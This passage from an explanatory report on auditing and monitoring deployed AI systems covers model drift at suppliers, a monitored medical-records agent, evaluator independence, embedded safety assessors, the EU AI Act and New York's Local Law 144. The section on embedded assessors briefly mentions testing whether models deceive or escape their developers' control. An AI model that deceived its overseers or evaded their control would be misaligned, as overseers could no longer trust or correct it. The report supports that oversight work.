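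This simple version is much slower to detect a rise in errors after a long spell of good performance, because the gambler has by then lost nearly everything. The hospital can start a new bet every few months, accepting a new 5% risk each time, or use a method designed to find when a change began. Zhou and colleagues include methods of the second kind.

They also let auditors choose each new case based on earlier results, which is how people look for failures in practice. In their experiments, this sometimes led to a firm conclusion after only 20 cases, though so few cases can reveal only large failures. Passing such a search is also less informative than failing it, because a pass shows that the system is sound across all sizeable groups only if the auditor's strategy would have found a weak group if one existed.

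### Fairness and safety as limits to test

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose a way to monitor systems that treats fairness and safety as limits a system must stay within. The data are too noisy and incomplete to show for certain whether a system has broken a limit, so the auditor keeps estimating the risk that it has, and the operator intervenes when that risk gets too high.

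A hospital might require that the rate of serious errors for patients with limited English be no more than 1 percentage point above the rate for other patients. If the estimated gap is 3 points, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5, the system has very probably broken the limit. If the gap is 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8, the hospital can't tell whether it has. Given the sample sizes above, results for small groups will often be this unclear, so the hospital should decide in advance how to handle them. It could, for example, have an interpreter check those patients' summaries until the answer is clear.

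The approach depends on choosing the right limit. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a score used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called it unfair to Black defendants because of its false positive rates, while its developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Software for continuous fairness auditing has since supported both claims, so whether a monitor raised an alarm would have depended on which measure it used. Safety is harder still to monitor, because developers have often assumed they will know unsafe behaviour when they see it, which leaves no defined limit to test.

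In a short position paper without a new experiment, Vadlamani and colleagues suggest counting an audit as successful if its results lead to an updated model that passes. But a developer who keeps updating and retesting on the same cases may eventually pass by luck, so each update should be tested on new cases.

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that, without assumptions about how the world will change, monitoring can establish whether a finite series of decisions is fair but not whether the system will be fair in the long run. The system's own decisions can change who applies next, since people from a group it often rejects may stop applying.

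### When the supplier changes the model

Many organisations rent a model from a supplier, who can change it without asking them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much this matters by repeating the same fairness audit three times over 13 months, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

Each model played an investor, reading a pitch for a new company and a short profile of the founder, then deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the profiles differed only in the founder's university and the founder's name, which suggested gender and origin. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

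Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The prompts were identical, but its overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would explain. The advantage for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over white American ones had fallen from 0.30 to zero. No single change passed the strictest test, so the evidence supports only a shift in the overall pattern. The first round didn't record which model had answered, so the study can't show why the answers changed.

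The newer models still favored founders from elite universities. This preference appeared in all 16 runs of the main pitch, but its size and form varied. Among funded founders, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others, while its successor gave them about €9,000 more. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33, which an auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed. Three of the four comparisons between old and new models, including DeepSeek's, also span a year, so the new model may not be the only cause. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) similarly found that bias did not fall steadily across five generations of OpenAI models, so a customer can't assume that an upgrade will be fairer.

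Facchini then read the suppliers' documents to see how much warning customers get.

| Supplier | Stated notice for main models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for the audited model |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Had not yet retired the audited model |
| Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Withdrew the older model from the service Facchini used |
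| Google | None for stable versions | Gave about 3.5 months' notice for one model and redirected another to its successor |

In the most troubling case, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. Google announced the change in its changelog, but the model's answers gave no sign of it. None of the standard contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

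### When to audit again

Facchini advises organisations to use a fixed version of a model where they can, record which model answered each request, and keep the exact prompts and scoring rules. They should audit again whenever the supplier announces a model retirement or redirect, or when the technical fingerprint returned with a response changes. Regulators should tie new audits to these events rather than to a fixed schedule.

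This is good advice for announced changes, because an employer with a yearly audit could otherwise spend 11 months relying on results for a model it no longer uses. But retesting only after announced changes isn't enough. In Facchini's results, GPT-4.1 gave new answers under the same name, and no document dates a change that would explain them. The preference for elite universities in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, with no change of name. That could be ordinary variation between runs, but an organisation that waited for an announcement would not have retested the model.

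A sensible schedule therefore combines a full audit after every announced change with small, regular tests in between. Facchini's method suits this because it uses invented founders rather than real applicants. Small tests are less sensitive, however. The full audit of 5,400 calls could detect a change of about 0.10 standard deviations in the preference for elite universities, while a test of 540 calls could detect only a change of about 0.32 or more. If a small test showed a change, a full audit would follow.

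Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, because the bias persists after individual models are replaced. A bank or an investment fund would learn from such an audit what to look for, but not whether the bias in the model it uses is within a limit, because the size of the bias differed so much between models.

### A monitored agent in medical records

Hyperscribe is an AI agent that listens to a medical visit and turns it into entries in the patient's electronic record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Its maker, Canvas Medical, sells the record system to medical practices. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe how the company monitors it through four channels:

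- **Scored test cases.** Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 sets of scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real visits. The company runs each new version on all the cases before releasing it.
- **Comments from users.** Clinicians can send a comment during or after a visit.
- **Technical performance.** The company logs speed and failures at each step.
- **Cost.** It tracks computing fees and clinicians' hours.

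The channels revealed different problems. A clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The logs showed which step had gone wrong, and the engineers rewrote the instructions for that step and switched to software that was better at telling speakers apart. Another user couldn't stop a recording while it was paused, a problem that scores for note quality would not have shown. The technical logs showed that 6.6% of attempts to write a note in the experiments hit an error, though nearly all of these succeeded when automatically retried.

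Between September and December 2025, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. These changes are encouraging, but they don't show how often the tool made errors. There were only 107 comments, from early adopters who chose to write, and users who have given up on a tool may stop complaining. The share of complaints is also a poor guide to how serious they are. The paper gives "cross-patient data contamination" as an example of an issue needing longer investigation, and one report of that could matter more than dozens about layout.

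The median score on the test cases rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. The first four versions, which introduced new instructions and data formats, scored about the same. Nearly all of the gain came with the fifth, when the company moved to newer underlying models. The monitoring helped engineers fix particular faults, but most of the measured improvement probably came from the companies that built those models.

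The computing cost $25,334, or about $3,600 for each new version. The clinicians spent 919 hours, which comes to about $92,000 at the roughly $100 an hour implied by the paper's figures. Expert time is the main expense, but the company can reuse the criteria for later versions.

Canvas Medical funded the study, and its staff and contractors wrote much of the paper. The study shows that a company can run this kind of monitoring at a manageable cost. It has no comparison group and does not report patient outcomes, so it does not show that the monitoring benefits patients. It also does not report results for subgroups.

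### Learning from logs without reading them

Chatbot logs are the best record of what people do with a system, and they contain things that users might tell nobody else. Removing names isn't enough to make the logs anonymous, because a phrase like "the only midwife on the island" still identifies a person. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity in an incident report could also identify people.

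One solution is to have software summarise and group the conversations, so that people see only descriptions of the groups, as in the study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues. An operator should also keep anything that could identify a user out of the summaries, and discard any group with too few users (say, fewer than 50).

Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in aggregate. Its developers describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which protecting users' privacy means reporting less detail. For example, a tool that reports only patterns involving at least 50 users would miss a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to 12 people. The operator could lower the minimum for the most serious harms, or let a few trained reviewers open flagged conversations and log each access. Both options reduce some users' privacy, so the operator should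 tell users about them beforehand. Clio's developers also acknowledge that it can't definitively show what users intended or directly observe a chatbot's effects on society.

Checking for fairness sharpens the conflict, because an evaluator can't tell whether a chatbot serves children or elderly people badly without knowing which users belong to those groups. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted this information without identifying anyone. Asking volunteers for it, as described in the section on fairness, is less intrusive than guessing every user's age or language.

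Monitoring a system can also become surveillance of the people who work with it, as with the teachers in CIRCLE's monitoring stage. A hospital that counts how often each doctor corrects a summary could use the counts to rank or discipline doctors. Doctors who expect this may lose trust and start making pointless corrections, which would make the counts unreliable. The hospital can report only departmental averages, delete the individual counts after calculating those averages, and rule out using the counts in staff appraisals. It would still need an exception for a doctor whose unchecked summaries put patients in danger, and it should tell staff in advance what would trigger that exception.

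## Who evaluates, and what the law requires

Canvas Medical's study of its own monitoring may well be right, but a hospital has more reason to trust a good result from an evaluator with nothing to gain from it.

| Kind of evaluation | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation that makes or uses the system | Amsterdam tests Smart Check for bias |
| Second-party | An outsider working for the maker, the user or a funder | The University of Cambridge tests facial recognition for Essex Police |
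| Third-party | An outsider with no such tie | Journalists at Lighthouse Reports examine Smart Check |

People use terms such as "third party" loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and runs a system. That could include a consultant the company pays.

### Independence, access and the right to publish

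An evaluator is *independent* if they lose nothing by reporting bad news. An auditor who hopes the company they audit will hire them again next year has a reason to soften their findings.

*Access* determines which questions an evaluator can answer. Diakopoulos treats *black-box* access, in which an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, as the minimum. *White-box* access adds the model's parameters, training procedures and source code, and *outside-the-box* access adds context such as the training data. With black-box access, an outsider could discover that the visit summariser leaves out more when patients speak Spanish, but they would probably need more access to find out why.

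Some contracts forbid buyers from testing the AI systems they license. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that was about to license a generative AI tool when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The vendor dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so other buyers may also have more bargaining power than they think. Outside auditors can be blocked too. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across government databases, but it was refused access and could publish only its method and its human rights findings.

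The *right to publish* determines whether anyone else learns the result. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the auditing organisation Eticas has completed three audits of systems in Latin America, but only one of the reports is public.

It is hard for an evaluator to be independent, free to publish and well informed all at once. Companies more readily open their systems to evaluators they have hired and can restrain. The journalists in Amsterdam were independent and free to publish, but they were unusually well informed only because of a public records request and the city's willingness to run their tests.

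### Assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing then is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's controls, which nobody can examine by testing a model. Apollo evaluates AI models for safety and hopes to work as an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument is sound.

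The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October, and OpenAI's with Apollo, which the two announced in November. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
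|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each agreed question needs, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
| Power over findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within predefined categories, and decides what falls into a category | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
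| What the evaluator can disclose | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI signed up three other assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

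OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but critics think the company has fallen short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. These limits matter because evaluators often learn what to ask only through informal conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

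The new terms are still better than the old ones. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

METR's first results show how much the detailed terms of an outside assessment matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR then published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepts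 that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So a reader learns what METR thinks but can't check most of the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that a field can't develop standards from opaque judgments. METR's own report supports this objection. METR acknowledges there that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gives the public more reason to want to see it.

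Funding is the other difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

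These assessors mostly investigate whether models might deceive or escape the control of the companies that build them. They don't check whether the visit summariser works on a particular hospital's wards or whether a hiring tool treated an applicant fairly, so the law matters more for such systems.

### The EU's procedure for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit or judging who is eligible for welfare. Smart Check would probably have been classed as high-risk. Three articles of the Act deal directly with evaluation in use.

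| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60: testing in real conditions | A supplier that tests a system on real people before release, outside a sandbox supervised by a regulator | Get a national authority to approve a test plan, register the test, obtain participants' informed consent, and make sure staff can reverse or disregard the outputs |
| 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Before first use, describe who is affected, how the system could harm them, who oversees it and how people can complain, then notify the authority |
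| 72: monitoring after release | The supplier | Follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life |

A test under Article 60 can last up to six months, and the supplier can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and explaining why. If the authority doesn't respond to the test plan within 30 days, the supplier can generally go ahead. Participants can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted.

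Had Article 60 applied to Amsterdam's pilot, the city would normally have needed consent from each of the nearly 1,600 applicants. That would have protected them but weakened the evidence, because applicants with something to hide had the most reason to refuse. The city would then have tested the model on unusually honest people and might have concluded that the model found too little.

Article 27 would have changed less, since Amsterdam had already carried out privacy and human rights assessments. The article requires an organisation to describe possible harms, but not to justify using the system or get the affected people's agreement. The city could have recorded the Participation Council's objection and continued, much as it did.

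Article 72 addresses a gap, because few suppliers of medical AI have planned any monitoring. However, the supplier needs data that its customers hold. A company that sells a hiring tool can count its recommendations, but it will rarely know who got the job or how well they did it unless employers share that information.

For most high-risk purposes outside biometrics, the supplier also certifies its own compliance, so the Act relies largely on first-party evaluation. Davis, Martin and Moon (*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, 2026) add that the Act gives little guidance on how to carry out an audit, such as who should take part or which qualities they should assess. Researchers haven't supplied that guidance either. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 works on auditing whole AI systems, and nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

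The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Most systems on the market before then are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly.

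One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Once the Commission formally cites a finished standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Following a draft doesn't give a company that presumption, so for now the supplier of a hiring tool has to choose its own fairness measure and defend the choice.

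### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced a narrower law since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it for bias within the year before use. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

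The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply. The law also doesn't require figures for age or disability.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision or can override human judgment. An employer can decide privately that its managers have the final say and publish nothing. An outsider can't distinguish that employer from one that ignores the law, which is what the researchers mean by "null compliance".

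The city could make the distinction but made little effort to. The New York State Comptroller audited the enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

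The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because rejected applicants can't know that software was involved unless the employer tells them. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which should improve enforcement. But auditors will still be able to pool results across jobs, which can hide discrimination (see the section on fairness).

### Audits in the Global South

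Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published external audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 in ten years, and 10 to 15 by the strictest definition. They found no full audits from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. By comparison, Britain has 524 firms that sell AI assurance.

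Four faults recur in the systems that Eticas evaluated:

- **The wrong target.** Developers predicted something because it was easy to predict, not because it was what mattered.
- **Performance claims that ignore prevalence.** A claim that sounded impressive collapsed once the auditors took into account how rare the condition was.
- **Unfamiliar people.** Models scored groups who weren't in the training data.
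- **Bias that survives deletion.** Removing characteristics such as ethnicity from the data didn't remove the bias from the results.

A national child-welfare system had at least two of these. It scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables, and often assessed children who were not in its training data. The auditors concluded that it worked in practice as a poverty detector. They delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody has released it.

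The one audit that Eticas published in full concerns Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting dangerously worse. According to Civic Tech Field Guide (2025), it classifies a patient's risk from their last five sets of vital signs, and had analysed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 centres. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit, which appeared in 2021. The audit looked mainly for bias, but also found gaps in data protection and in how the warnings fitted into the hospitals' existing decision-making.

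Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of auditors is mainly due to a lack of money rather than skill. Auditors appear where somebody pays for audits, and no major funder of AI in these regions makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants. Brazil's national AI plan assigns less than 0.5% of its budget of about $4.25 billion to oversight, or under about $21 million. A few development banks and foundations fund many of the most important systems, so they could require independent evaluation without waiting for new laws.

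The researchers have an interest in this conclusion, because Eticas sells the service they want funders to require. Their count also relies on their own work. Even so, their argument about incentives is convincing, and a region with hundreds of public algorithms and a handful of audits has too few audits, whether or not one trusts Eticas's methods. But requiring audits as a condition of funding is not enough, since Eticas finished the child-welfare audit and the public still learned nothing from it. Funders should also require publication, and settle this before the audit starts, when the operator still wants the grant.

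### Evaluation as a continuing legal duty

Local Law 144 requires an audit once a year, but an audit can go out of date much sooner. Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation should continue for as long as an organisation uses a system, and that much of the legal basis for this already exists in the American federal government.

Congress has long required agencies to set performance goals, report on them and plan evaluations of their programmes. Procurement law lets them check the quality of what they buy. Ho and colleagues think debates about AI have overlooked this tradition and treated benchmarks, red teaming and audits as though governments had no experience of evaluation. An agency that uses AI to process benefit claims is running a programme and should evaluate it as it would any other, with pilots, randomised trials and routine quality checks in proportion to the risk.

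Recent White House rules partly address this. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before deploying it, write an impact assessment and keep monitoring for changes. Their contracts mustn't prevent them from testing what they buy, so a federal agency could not have accepted the clause that the law school nearly signed.

Ho and colleagues identify a lack of independence and a lack of resources as the main obstacles. The rules require an independent reviewer for each impact assessment, but this person works for the same agency. Resources are a problem because agencies have so much to evaluate. In 2024 they reported 1,700 uses of AI, more than twice as many as the year before, and labelled over a tenth of them as affecting people's rights or safety. If each of those roughly 170 systems needed two evaluators, agencies would need about 340 qualified people.

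The rules can also change quickly. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI within about a year, although it kept most of the duties. Acts of Congress last longer, which is a good reason to build on them. But all of these laws bind government agencies, not private hospitals or employers. Ho and colleagues hope to inform private practice too. Federal purchasing might help if vendors drop their bans on testing from all contracts, not just federal ones.

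### A design for third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, propose a way for outsiders to do this work. They borrow the terms *assurance* and *audit* from accounting. In their usage, an audit looks for violations in a system's results, usually after deployment. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, can start much earlier, and aims to improve the system.

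They set five requirements for the process. It should cover both process and results, include everyone from managers to the communities affected, give clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and rest on evidence that it works. Their prototype has four parts:

1. A chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life.
2. Interview questions for each of those people.
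3. A rubric for comparing the system and its development with best practice.
4. A template for the final report.

The researchers tried the process on a tool that labels business documents in a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report that the process was usable in both organisations and helped identify problems specific to each system. They also say it needs to be flexible and well timed.

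This is more testing than most such proposals get, but it is still limited. The researchers applied their own method, so the trials don't show that an ordinary assessor could apply it. No one compared the two systems with similar ones that hadn't been assessed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that a better process causes better results, and that showing this would take long studies across several fields.

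In cooperative assurance, staff may speak more openly because the assessor has come to help, and they can fix problems while this is still cheap. But a voluntary process attracts organisations that already want to improve. An employer that suspects its hiring tool is biased has a good reason to stay away, so assurance can't replace a mandatory audit.

### Paperwork or change?

Many people expect compulsory audits to produce documents instead of better systems, and New York's experience supports this. Employers there pay for a calculation that few publish and that has no failing result. Kim and colleagues write that audits in general rarely lead to accountability. Diakopoulos makes a similar but milder point, that an audit only produces information, which someone else then has to use.

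But some audits have changed systems. The best evidence comes from facial analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three companies had since released new versions, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The difference suggests that the first audit contributed to the improvement, though two companies make a small comparison group.

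In Buenos Aires, civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system that the law allowed the city to use only to find fugitives. Court-appointed experts found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives, and the system was declared unconstitutional in 2022. In a less dramatic case, OpenAI reports that it changed how it tested the worst-case dangers of an open model after outside assessors reviewed its method.

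None of these audits was a routine legal requirement, so they don't prove that compulsory audits work, but they do suggest what a law would need. In the first case the auditors could name the companies publicly, and in the second a court could obtain the evidence and rule on it. Local Law 144 requires publication, but it lets employers decide whether they have anything to publish, and the city seldom checked.

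The city could fix this fairly easily by requiring every employer that screens applicants with software to declare it, including those that believe the law doesn't cover their tool. Inspectors could then examine a random sample, job by job, with the power to demand the data. This would add some paperwork, but it would let the city distinguish employers with nothing to report from those that are hiding something.
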